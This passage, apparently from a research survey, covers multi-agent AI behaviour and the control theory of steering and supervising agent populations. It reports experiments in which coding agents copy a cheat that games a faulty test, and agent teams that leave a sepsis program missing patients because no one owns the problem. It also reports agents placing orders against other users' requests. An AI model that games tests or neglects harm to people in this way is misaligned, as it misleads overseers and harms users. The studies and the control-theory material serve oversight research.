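Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent. The share reached only 12% when those honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, so a single cheater does not make cheating spread on every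 task. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, while 20% copied the same cheat when it had no label.

The habit of cheating carried over to new tasks within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, where the rates were 39% and 32%.

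Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may not resist such influence as well. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating starts to spread in ordinary work.

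### Problems that no agent owns

A team can also behave worse than its members when nobody sets a bad example. Anthropic had found in earlier experiments that teams of agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models to investigate why.

In the main task set by Srinivasan and colleagues, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating only 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to give up one of the goals. The study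 compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, in which each programmer wrote one part of the program. Most set-ups were run about 30 times.

Teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither a model's ability nor its gap on one task would have predicted its gap on the other.

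Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. If they found that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to decide the problem was outside their task. This can be reasonable for each agent, since developers train models to stay within their instructions, but it leaves nobody responsible for the whole program.

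After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone in a run had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. This does not prove that these behaviours explain the gap, because a language model that knew each run's outcome labelled them, and runs in which agents test more may differ in other ways too. On the news task, the link was clear for only one of the five models.

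The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers chose which teams received each remedy. Group chats and mutual review, even when focused on safety, did not reliably close the gap. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, helped most models. Combining this with a written safety specification from the manager worked best, and on the sepsis task it brought teams level with single agents. Whether this works for models from other companies is unknown.

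### One agent per user

Unlike the programmers in the sepsis team, who had a common goal, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) served different people. In its 77 scenarios, users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for code changes before a release deadline. Either a single agent, the coordinator, acted for everyone, or each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to exchange messages. In one scenario, four users shared a budget of 100 million tokens, but their 92 jobs needed 288 million.

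Across the five models tested, separate agents produced worse results for the group than a coordinator did in all four settings. Without messages, the group failed completely in two of the settings. Messages helped but left substantial gaps. For group orders and bookings, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents. It also did better when the request concerned safety, such as eating early because of medication.

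Part of the cause was a race condition, in which the agent that placed the final order did so before the request reached it. Someone had sent that agent the request in 94% to 99% of cases, but it arrived before the order was placed in only 47% to 67%. Agents that had received the request by then met it in 56% to 68% of cases, and the others did in 19% to 36%.

To test this explanation, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases but blocked agents from placing the order until they had read all their messages. With Claude Opus 5, the agents met the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% when the cases were simply rerun. Letting only a designated lead place the order raised the rate to just 47%, no real improvement over rerunning. A lead helped the sepsis teams because nobody had been responsible for the whole program, but a lead cannot help much if it also acts before reading its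 messages.

Better timing would not solve every problem. In 65% to 77% of group-order cases, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against another user's request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish whether these changes caused the worse results. Using a single coordinating agent is not always possible either, because users with competing interests may not all accept it.

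### Which features to measure in company

To forecast a group's behaviour, a designer needs to know how each agent responds to the number of other agents, how many of them have taken an action, and whether anyone has approved it. A tester can measure this with a single agent by simulating the others. Baumann and Starnini described the other agents in a prompt, and Vaid planted a cheat in the shared record. An ordinary test of a lone agent leaves out these conditions, which is why the agent rarely cheats during it.

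The designer also needs to know how often agents make the same choice at the same time. Suppose two groups of nine agents each need at least six members to use resource A and at least two to use resource B to finish their work. If six agents in each group choose A and three choose B, both groups succeed. If all nine choose A in one group and only three do in the other, both fail, though two thirds of the agents choose A in either case. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this by adding random numbers to the prompts of 24 groups with the same requirement. The nine members of a group all saw the same number in one condition and different numbers in another, but the full set of prompts was identical. Giving members different numbers hardly changed how many agents chose A overall, but it mixed the choices within groups, and nine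 groups then finished all their work. Mean-field forecasts that treat agents' decisions as independent miss such effects.

Other behaviours appear only when several agents run at once. A lone agent is responsible for the whole task, so it cannot leave a problem to another agent, and it has no messages from other agents that could arrive too late. A tester has to divide the work among several agents and let them run at their own speeds to find out whether an agent takes on a problem that nobody assigned or acts before it has read its messages.

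The test team should also be as large as the real one. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that agents in a team tend to average the views of experts and non-experts instead of giving the experts more weight, and that this tendency grows with team size. Averaging also made teams more robust against members that tried to mislead them. A team of thirty could therefore make less use of its experts than a test with three agents suggests, and be better at resisting misleading members.

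## Steering a network of agents to a chosen state

The operator who kept the queue at about ten jobs controlled only its length. Control theorists set a higher standard, calling a system controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. For systems that follow linear equations, a short calculation shows whether this is possible. Linear equations describe language-model agents poorly, but they show why an operator who knows exactly how the agents behave may still be unable to steer them.

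### The rank test

Let x be a list of n numbers describing the system's state, u the input or inputs that the operator chooses, and x′ the rate at which x changes. A linear system follows

x′ = Ax + Bu

The matrix A describes how the parts of the state affect each other, and B describes how the inputs affect them. In the early 1960s Rudolf Kalman showed that the system is controllable exactly when the matrix

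[B, AB, A<sup>2</sup>B, …, A<sup>n−1</sup>B]

has rank n, meaning that n of its columns point in independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the state directly. The system then carries each push onward, which adds the directions in AB, then those in A<sup>2</sup>B, and so on. After n blocks, further multiplication adds no new directions. If the rank is below n, some part of the state is out of reach whatever the operator does.

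Suppose two trading agents adjust their prices towards a reference price u, which a leader publishes. We can measure all prices from their starting level, so that everything begins at 0:

x<sub>1</sub>′ = u − x<sub>1</sub>
x<sub>2</sub>′ = u − x<sub>2</sub>

Here B is (1, 1) and AB is (−1, −1), which is −B, so the rank is 1. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels u and leaves d′ = −d, where d is the difference between the two prices. Prices that start equal therefore stay equal, and any initial gap shrinks to 37% of its size in each unit of time, whatever the leader does.

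If the second agent reacts twice as fast, then x<sub>2</sub>′ = 2(u − x<sub>2</sub>), B becomes (1, 2), and AB becomes (−1, −4), so the rank is 2. The leader can now raise the first price by 1 and return the second to where it began, for example by publishing 6.80 for one unit of time and −0.92 for the next. Both prices rise at first and then fall, but the second falls faster and reaches 0 when the first is at 1.

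However, the leader cannot keep the prices there, because any constant reference price brings both agents to the same value and the gap closes again. Controllability guarantees only that the system can reach a state, which may be of little use to an operator who wants it to stay there.

### Followers that a leader cannot separate

In *Interacting with networks*, Egerstedt, Martini and colleagues (2012) extended this reasoning to larger groups. Each follower moves towards its neighbours at a speed equal to the sum of its differences from them, and one leader sets its own value freely. We can give the leader its own cell and sort the followers into as few cells as possible, so that all members of a cell have the same number of neighbours in every other cell. Differences between followers in the same cell shrink towards zero whatever the leader does, as they did for the two identical traders.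 The rank is at most the number of follower cells, so full control requires every follower to have its own cell.

Adding links can therefore reduce control. If every agent is linked to every other, all followers belong to one cell and the leader can steer only their average. In *Controllability Decompositions of Networked Systems Through Quotient Graphs*, Martini, Egerstedt and Bicchi give an example with nine followers arranged in a grid, where the leader has no more control than it would have over a network of three.

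Checking for symmetry can prove that a leader lacks full control, but not that it has full control, because a leader can also lack it in a network without symmetry. Suppose a leader is linked to a single follower with value y, and also to the first of four followers in a chain, with values x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>4</sub>. No two of these five followers are interchangeable, so each has its own cell. But y and the combination x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>4</sub> both follow the equation z′ = u − z, so the leader can never control the difference between them. Egerstedt and colleagues show that the same thing happens whenever the branches all have lengths from the series 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on.

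Symmetry is common in software because operators often start many copies of one program. If the copies follow fixed rules, start in the same state and receive the same broadcasts at the same points in their work, no broadcast can make them do different things. Differences in timing or random choices may make them behave differently, but the operator does not choose how. Operators can solve this by treating the copies differently, for instance by giving each its own number. In the experiment with groups of nine described earlier, otherwise identical language-model agents made a mix of choices because their random numbers differed within a group.

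### Counting driver nodes

Kalman's test requires knowing every entry of A and B, and *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) points out that these are often unknown for large networks. Structural controllability, which Ching-Tai Lin introduced in 1974, requires only a list of which agents influence which. If some choice of strengths for the existing links makes the system controllable, almost every choice does. The exceptions have probability zero if the strengths are drawn at random.

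In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási used this idea to count driver nodes, the agents that need their own independent input. They find the network's largest matching, which is the largest set of links in which no two start at the same agent and no two end at the same agent. If the network has N agents and this matching has M links, there are N − M driver nodes, or 1 if N − M is zero.

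| Network of five agents | Links in the largest matching | Driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| A chain in which each agent influences the next | 4 | 1 |
| A ring in which each agent influences the next | 5 | 1 |
| A coordinator that influences four workers | 1 | 4 |

A matching can include only one of the coordinator's links because they all start at the same agent. The workers receive the same signal c and follow x<sub>i</sub>′ = a<sub>i</sub>c, where a<sub>i</sub> is the strength of worker i's link. If worker 1's link is twice as strong as worker 2's, worker 1 always moves twice as far. The operator needs separate inputs to three of the workers, as well as one to the coordinator, to break these fixed ratios.

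The count is also easy to compute. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) uses an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of links times the square root of the number of agents. For 10,000 agents with a million links, that is about 100 million steps, which takes an ordinary computer seconds or minutes. Testing every possible set of driver nodes in a network of that size would take far too long.

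### What the diagram leaves out

Liu and colleagues' result assumes that an agent keeps its value forever when nothing influences it, unless the diagram includes a link from the agent to itself. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, object that most real components drift back towards a resting value, each at its own rate. In the equations, this drift acts as a link from each agent to itself. These self-links form a matching that covers every agent, so the number of driver nodes falls to one for any network. The coordinator with four workers then needs one input instead of four.

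The proof uses the same idea as the two-trader example. If every agent drifts at a different rate, a single input connected to all of them can steer them even if they have no links to each other. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) notes that this one input may have to reach every agent directly. Cowan and colleagues show that it is enough to connect the input to the smallest set of agents from which influence can spread to all the others.

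Cowan and colleagues do not believe that real networks are so easy to control. They conclude that the method is too sensitive to its assumptions to answer the practical question, though they accept that ignoring drift may be reasonable when the operator acts much faster than the agents drift. Structural controllability also ignores exceptions with probability zero, such as two agents that drift at exactly the same rate. This is a problem for software because copies of a program always drift at the same rate, which is very unlikely among cells or animals. For the two identical traders, the count gives one driver node, but the rank test shows that one input is not enough.

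Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, tested the method on networks of on-off switches. In one network, switch 1 influences switches 2 and 3, and switch 2 also influences switch 3. From this diagram, the method predicts that an operator who can flip switch 1 at any time can bring the network to any of its eight states. Gates and Rocha examined all 64 sets of rules that fit the diagram, and the prediction was right for eight of them.

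In two of these sets of rules, switch 2 copies the previous position of switch 1, but the rule for switch 3 determines which states the operator can reach. If switch 3 copies the previous position of switch 2, the operator can reach every state by feeding in the right pattern one step at a time. If switch 3 instead turns on only when switches 1 and 2 were both on in the previous step, switch 2 will also be on, because it copies switch 1. The operator can therefore never bring about a state in which switch 3 is on and switch 2 is off.

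The method did no better on models of real cells. For the division cycle of yeast, with 12 switches, it selected one driver node, and controlling that node could move the network, on average, to only about 2% of its other states. For a network of 17 genes and proteins in fruit flies, it selected several sets of four driver nodes, and the best set could reach about 7%. But controlling three switches was enough to move the fruit-fly network between all its attractors, the states or cycles in which it settles when left alone. For many purposes, moving a network between attractors is more useful than being able to put it in any state. An operator may not need to put 10,000 agents into an arbitrary combination of states if the group only ever settles into two or three patterns.

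### The cost of reaching a state

A system can also pass the rank test and still be impossible to steer in practice. Suppose the second trader reacts 1% faster than the first, instead of twice as fast. The rank is still 2. But to raise the first price by 1 and return the second to 0 in the same two steps, the leader would have to publish a reference price of about 432 and then −157, and both traders' prices would rise above 270 along the way. Cowan and colleagues argue that whether a system is almost uncontrollable in this sense matters more than the result of the structural test.

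The problem gets worse with distance from the input. Suppose agents form a chain in which the input sets how fast the first agent's value changes, the first agent's value sets how fast the second's changes, and so on. According to the diagram, the chain needs one driver node, however long it is. All values start at 0, and the operator wants the last one to be at 1 and all the others back at 0 after one unit of time. Control theorists measure the energy of an input by squaring it and adding up the result over time. The table gives the smallest energy needed for this change.

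| Agents in the chain | Smallest energy needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 720 |
| 4 | 100,800 |
| 5 | 25,401,600 |

If the operator allows two units of time, the figure for five agents falls by a factor of 512. Adding inputs further along the chain also lowers it, so using the fewest possible driver nodes is often a poor choice. For software agents, the figure seldom represents physical energy, but real inputs still have limits. An exchange may reject a reference price of 432, for example, or the agents may make disastrous trades before the price comes down.

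### From equations to prompts

Some of this theory extends to agents that learn. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) studies a controller that plays repeated games against programs that adjust their strategies by a known rule. For several learners, it gives conditions that guarantee control but no exact test like Kalman's, because each change in the controller's play affects all the learners at once.

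Language models have no known rule to analyse. The state is a text, and the input is usually another text. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argue that this need not prevent control, because engineers steered jet engines and chemical plants without fully understanding them, by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them through feedback. They propose doing the same to a model while it generates text. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, favour a more cautious design for physical systems. The language model only adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with proven stability makes the fast corrections. The guarantee still depends on a limit to the errors in the model's outputs, and Du and Chan call the widespread lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem.

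In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) replace the rank test with sampling. They choose a feature of the output that a program can measure, such as length or formality, and divide its range into N bins. The reachable set contains the bins that some sequence of prompts can move the output into from a given opening of a conversation. The controllable set contains the bins reachable from nearly all openings.

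The guarantee comes from the same calculation as the limit on failure rates in testing. If the sampled prompts reach a bin with probability at least p, the chance that it never appears in m independent conversations is at most (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one such bin is at most N times this. For ten bins and p = 5%, 104 conversations are enough to find all of them with 95% confidence. A second formula gives the number of openings to sample. To find the bins that at least 90% of openings can reach, with an error allowance of 5%, a tester could run 180 conversations from each of 57 openings, or about 10,000 in total. The overall confidence would be just under 90%.

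The method works for any model because it assumes nothing about the model's internals. But the guarantee covers only the prompts, openings and measurements that the tester chose. A bin that never appeared may still be reachable with a prompt that the sampling almost never produces, and an attacker would look for such a prompt.

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models to write stories with a target formality between 0 and 1, which another program scored. After each attempt, an automatic reply gave the model the target, its score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the first prompt, none of the models could reach the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models often overshot the target despite the feedback.

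A fully controllable model can produce every value, but not necessarily when asked for it. It might produce a formality of 0.3 whenever a user requests 0.7, so the user has to find out which request produces 0.7. In a test of Qwen models, larger ones reached more of the range, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for values picked at random. Results varied greatly between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and texts of a requested length, while the best image generator missed the requested number of objects, between 0 and 20, by a median of 3.5. Much larger current models may do better on all of these tasks.

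These experiments steered one model at a time. The same sampling could in principle be applied to a team by treating the whole team as the unknown system, but it needs at least as many samples as bins. If every combination of the agents' individual conditions has its own bin, the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of agents, and sampling soon becomes impractical. A tester would have to use a single measurement of the whole team instead, such as whether it broke a certain rule.

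### Minorities that overturn a convention

Operators often care only about how many agents do something, so they can try to steer a population by controlling a few of its members. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) analyses groups in which controlled leaders repel uncontrolled followers, as dogs drive sheep. It derives the minimum number of leaders needed to give the followers a chosen distribution in space. This minimum depends partly on how randomly the followers move.

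In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) looked for a similar minimum among language-model agents. In each step of their experiment, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last few interactions, usually five, but was not told that it belonged to a larger population. Groups of 24 agents settled on a shared name with all four models tested.

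Ashery and colleagues then started populations in which every agent remembered only one name, and added committed agents that always used another. The population remained mixed until the number of committed agents passed a threshold, above which everyone switched to the new name. Earlier experiments with people had put this threshold at about 25% of the group. With language models it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. The 2% figure came from a population of 48, where a single committed agent was enough. However, agents in that population remembered only three interactions instead of five, so the difference between the extremes may not be due to the models alone.

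In each pair of names, one was stronger, meaning that populations without a convention were more likely to settle on it. Replacing the stronger name took more committed agents than replacing the weaker one. With Llama 3.1, populations that started with the weaker name abandoned it without any committed agents.

Testing a lone agent would not have revealed which name was stronger. In 10,000 first choices between Q and M, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. The bias appeared only once agents had a history. By the third interaction, 56% chose M, because agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An operator who wants to know how many agents it takes to change a convention therefore has to measure that number for the particular model and pair of options.

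*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) disputes that the agents developed conventions spontaneously. It argues that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options after each success, which makes agreement almost automatic. But in the published description, agents see the full list of names every time. Barrie and Törnberg also showed the rules of the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move, so the agents may have been reproducing published research from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that an agent can recognise the game without knowing which name to choose as the conventions around it change.

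Steering depends more on whether the behaviour persists outside the game than on where it comes from. A model that recognises a textbook exercise may act differently when the convention is a file format or a safety procedure, and Ashery and colleagues tested only letters as conventions. They also paired agents at random. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), which uses simpler simulated agents, the threshold depends on who meets whom and how the agents move.

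Agents pushed into a consensus may stay there after the pressure is removed. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, gave 30 agents a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. They gradually increased the share of agents that never gave up the claim, then reduced it to zero. Once all the agents believed the claim, they kept believing it even when no permanent believers remained. The gap between the share of permanent believers needed to start a consensus and the share needed to maintain it was widest for the least plausible temperature.

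This experiment shows that an operator who adds agents to establish a practice cannot assume that removing them will restore the old one. It does not show that a false belief would survive a correction, because the agents were small models that received only a count of the neighbours that believed the claim, and no evidence against it.

### Incentives that switch a population

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether an operator can move a population of agents gradually by adjusting what they earn. The experiment placed 20 agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on a line of positions numbered 0 to 15. In each of 18 rounds, every agent chose a position. The reward rose by g for each step from position 0 to a peak of 12g at position 12, then fell. The operator wanted the agents at position 0 and paid a bonus of γ there. Agents also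 earned a small amount for sharing a position with their neighbours.

Qian tried three values of g and three of γ, running each combination eight times, for 72 runs in all. The table shows the average position over the last 12 rounds.

| Bonus at position 0 (γ) | Peak reward of 3.0 | Peak reward of 8.4 | Peak reward of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |

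Whenever the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 20 agents were at position 0 in every measured round of all eight runs. Otherwise most runs ended near the peak, but the averages of 10.2 and 10.6 also include runs that ended far from it. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, for example, seven runs ended between 10.0 and 14.6 and one ended at 0.3, though the runs differed only by chance.

Qian had planned to test a formula from mean-field theory, the method of averaging over neighbours used in the previous section. According to the formula, the population's average distance from the target should change smoothly with g and γ, provided the agents remain spread out. The agents clustered in all 72 runs, so this condition never held, and Qian reported that the test was inconclusive. In two earlier attempts with a much smaller model, the agents barely responded to the incentives.

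The jump is not very surprising, because an agent working alone that always took the larger of two payments would produce nearly the same table. The bonus applied only at position 0 and the reward rose in a straight line, so apart from the payment for sharing a position, no position in between was ever the best choice. If the operator had instead charged agents a penalty that grew with the square of their distance from position 0, the best position would have moved gradually as the penalty changed, and capable agents might have followed it. The experiment shows that a population can respond in jumps, but not that populations of language models always do. Chance probably decided the mixed runs, because the first agent to leave a crowd loses the payment for sharing a position.

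In *The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026), agents decided whether to quarantine during a simulated epidemic. A new points system changed their incentives and reduced the peak share of infected agents from about 50% to about 30%. Because the experiment replaced one incentive scheme with another, it does not show what a series of small changes would have done.

Starting from a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, Qian also tried changing either the bonus or g, which sets the peak reward, by 0.5. Raising the bonus to 6.5 had no effect. Lowering g from 0.7 to 0.2 brought all 20 agents to position 0 in all eight runs. Qian concludes that an intervention on such a population either pushes it into a different attractor or does nothing measurable. But the first change raised the bonus by only 8%, while the second cut the peak reward by 71%, from 8.4 to 2.4. Qian labels this comparison exploratory because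 the planned analysis could not be carried out.

Even with these limits, the result shows that small trials can mislead. Suppose an operator with a peak reward of 8.4 raises the bonus from 2 to 3, then to 4 and 5, and sees no change. The operator could easily conclude that the bonus doesn't work, although a bonus of 9 would probably move every agent. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An operator who cuts a safety bonus from 18 to 14, and then to 10, may see perfect compliance each time and conclude that the bonus is unnecessary, but a further cut to 6 would move most populations to the other end of the line. To find the threshold, the operator has to test large changes in a simulated copy of the population and repeat each test many times, because a single run near the threshold may end either way.

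Qian's evidence comes from one model in a game with 20 agents, and real agents usually have more than two attractive options. Splitting agents between outcomes may also require a different kind of input. No bonus in Qian's grid would have put ten agents at position 0 and ten at position 12, because every agent faced the same payments and the group nearly always gathered in one place. This resembles the problem of the leader with two identical followers. The natural remedy is to offer different agents different payments. Qian suggests that agents with different goals might remain spread out, but nobody has yet tested this in the same game.

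## Forbidding behaviour when observation is partial

An operator who cannot steer a group of agents to a chosen state may still be able to prevent certain sequences of events. In the 1980s the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham worked out when this is possible. Their theory, supervisory control, describes a system by the order of its events and leaves out their timing. A supervisor is a program that watches these events and blocks some of those that could come next.

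### Rules that a supervisor can enforce

Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, start from a finite list of events. A supervisor can block the controllable events at any time, but it cannot block the uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down. Let L be the set of all finite sequences of events that can occur without a supervisor, K the set of those that a rule allows, and Σ<sub>u</sub> the set of uncontrollable events. We assume that K isn't empty and that a rule which allows a sequence also allows every beginning of it. A supervisor that sees every event can then restrict the system to exactly the sequences in K if and only if

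KΣ<sub>u</sub> ∩ L ⊆ K

Here KΣ<sub>u</sub> is the set of sequences formed by adding one uncontrollable event to an allowed sequence. In words, if the rule allows everything that has happened so far and an uncontrollable event can come next, it must allow that event too.

Suppose agent A sends orders to an outside supplier, and an administrator freezes the accounts at the end of the month. An order delivered later would make the accounts wrong, so the rule is "no delivery after a freeze". The supervisor can block "send" and "freeze" but not "deliver", because nobody can recall an order once it is sent. For simplicity, at most one order is in transit at a time.

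The rule allows the sequence "send, freeze" because nothing has arrived since the freeze. But "deliver" can come next, and the rule forbids "send, freeze, deliver". The formula therefore fails, and no supervisor can enforce the rule by waiting until a violation is about to happen. An operator trying to stop a group of agents has the same problem with messages in transit.

*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) describes an algorithm that works backwards from the violation. It repeatedly removes states from which an uncontrollable event breaks the rule, along with states that the system can no longer reach or from which it can no longer complete its tasks. In the example, it removes one state.

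| State | What can happen next | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Not frozen, no order in transit | Send or freeze | Allows both |
| Not frozen, order in transit | Deliver or freeze | Blocks the freeze |
| Frozen, no order in transit | Send | Blocks the order |
| Frozen, order in transit | Deliver | Keeps the system out of this state |

The supervisor in the table blocks the freeze until the order in transit has arrived, and blocks new orders after the freeze. A supervisor that blocked every order would also be correct, but it would forbid more than necessary. The one in the table is the most permissive correct supervisor, because it allows every sequence that any other correct supervisor allows.

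Ramadge and Wonham proved that their model always has such a best solution. If two sets of sequences satisfy the formula, so does their union, because an uncontrollable event that follows a sequence in one of the sets leads to another sequence in the same set. The best solution is therefore the union of all the sets that satisfy the formula and stay within the rule. Sometimes this union is empty, which means no supervisor can enforce the rule.

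The supervisor allows the freeze but does not make it happen. If several orders could be in transit at once and A kept sending more, the administrator might wait forever. Ramadge and Wonham often also require that the system can always still complete its tasks, but this only keeps the freeze possible and does not guarantee it. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can also force certain events, and proves that a most permissive solution still exists.

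Computing the solution takes time at most proportional to m²n² for a system with m states and a rule that takes n states to describe. However, m grows exponentially with the number of agents, so designers often write a separate supervisor for each rule and let an event occur only if all of them allow it. Ramadge and Wonham describe a small factory where two machines put parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. A single supervisor for all four of the factory's rules had 96 states, but several very simple supervisors, such as one that counts free places in the buffer, together had the same effect. Supervisors that are correct separately can still block each other. For example, neither a freeze nor a backup can happen if one supervisor allows a freeze only after a backup and another allows a backup only after a freeze.

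### Sequences that look the same

Suppose the supplier does not report deliveries, so the supervisor sees only the orders and the freezes. The sequences "send" and "send, deliver" then look the same to the supervisor, so it cannot block the freeze after the first and allow it after the second, as it should.

A rule is observable if, whenever two allowed sequences look the same to the supervisor and the same event can follow both, the rule either allows that event after both or forbids it after both. A supervisor with a partial view can exactly enforce a rule if and only if the rule is observable and satisfies the formula. In the example, the best the supervisor can do is allow a freeze only before the first order. If the supplier acknowledged each delivery, the supervisor could wait for the acknowledgement and would withhold the freeze only slightly longer than necessary.

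With a partial view, there may be no most permissive supervisor. Suppose the supervisor can withdraw A's permission to order but sees neither orders nor deliveries. It can let A order freely and never allow a freeze, or it can forbid all orders and allow the freeze. Each option allows something that the other forbids. Combining them would mean allowing the freeze before an order but not after one, and the supervisor cannot tell whether A has ordered, so someone has to choose between the two options.

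*Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) describes the usual way around this, a stricter condition called normality, which requires that the supervisor can always determine from its observations whether the system is still within the allowed sequences. A most permissive solution then exists, but the supervisor never blocks an event it cannot observe. In the example, it lets A order freely and never allows a freeze, even if the administrator prefers the other option.

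In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two vehicles share a one-way track with four sections and must never be in the same section at the same time. The supervisor cannot see the vehicles pass one of the junctions. The normal solution makes the second vehicle wait at the start until the first has entered the last section, and leaves one of the stoplights unused.

### Several supervisors with different views

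In large networks, often no single program sees every event. Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, studied how several local supervisors can enforce rules that apply to a whole system. Each supervisor can see some events and block some events, and an event occurs only if no supervisor blocks it.

*The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) restates the condition that Rudie and Wonham called co-observability. Whenever an event must not come next, at least one supervisor that can block it must be able to tell this from its own observations. That is, the rule must not allow the event after any allowed sequence that looks the same to that supervisor as the one that occurred. Local supervisors can exactly enforce a rule if and only if it is co-observable and satisfies the formula for uncontrollable events.

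Suppose agent B orders from a second supplier. Supervisor 1 observes agent A's orders and deliveries and can block the orders, and supervisor 2 has the same role for B. Both observe the freeze and can block it. If the freeze must wait until nothing is in transit, each supervisor blocks it while its own agent has an order in transit, and neither needs information about the other agent.

Now suppose the accountants can correct one late delivery by hand but not two, so the supervisors should block the freeze only when both agents have an order in transit. Supervisor 1 can't distinguish this case from one where only A has an order in transit and the freeze should be allowed. Supervisor 2 can't distinguish it from one where only B does. So the rule is not co-observable, even though the two supervisors together see every event.

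This can be solved by allowing the freeze if at least one supervisor approves it, and having each supervisor approve whenever its own agent has nothing in transit. This method would fail for the first rule, where one approval is not enough. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) lists both methods and some more elaborate ones. If the freeze were allowed only when both agents had an order in transit or neither did, both methods would fail, and the supervisors would have to communicate.

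Rudie and Willems showed how to check co-observability for two supervisors in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the number of states. Their method follows the real sequence of events alongside one lookalike sequence for each supervisor. If the system and the rule each have 100 states, it searches about 100 million combinations, which a computer can do. Building the supervisors can be much harder than checking that they exist, and no method can always do it in polynomial time. If the designer accepts any behaviour between a required minimum and an allowed maximum, then even checking whether suitable supervisors exist can't always be done in polynomial time, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

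### Questions that no algorithm can answer

A designer can use co-observability to check whether local supervisors can enforce one exact set of sequences. The designer may instead want to know whether any local supervisors can keep the system from breaking a rule while leaving it able to complete its tasks. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* reports that this question is undecidable. It becomes decidable if the system need not be able to complete its tasks, and supervisors that block as much as they can then often suffice.

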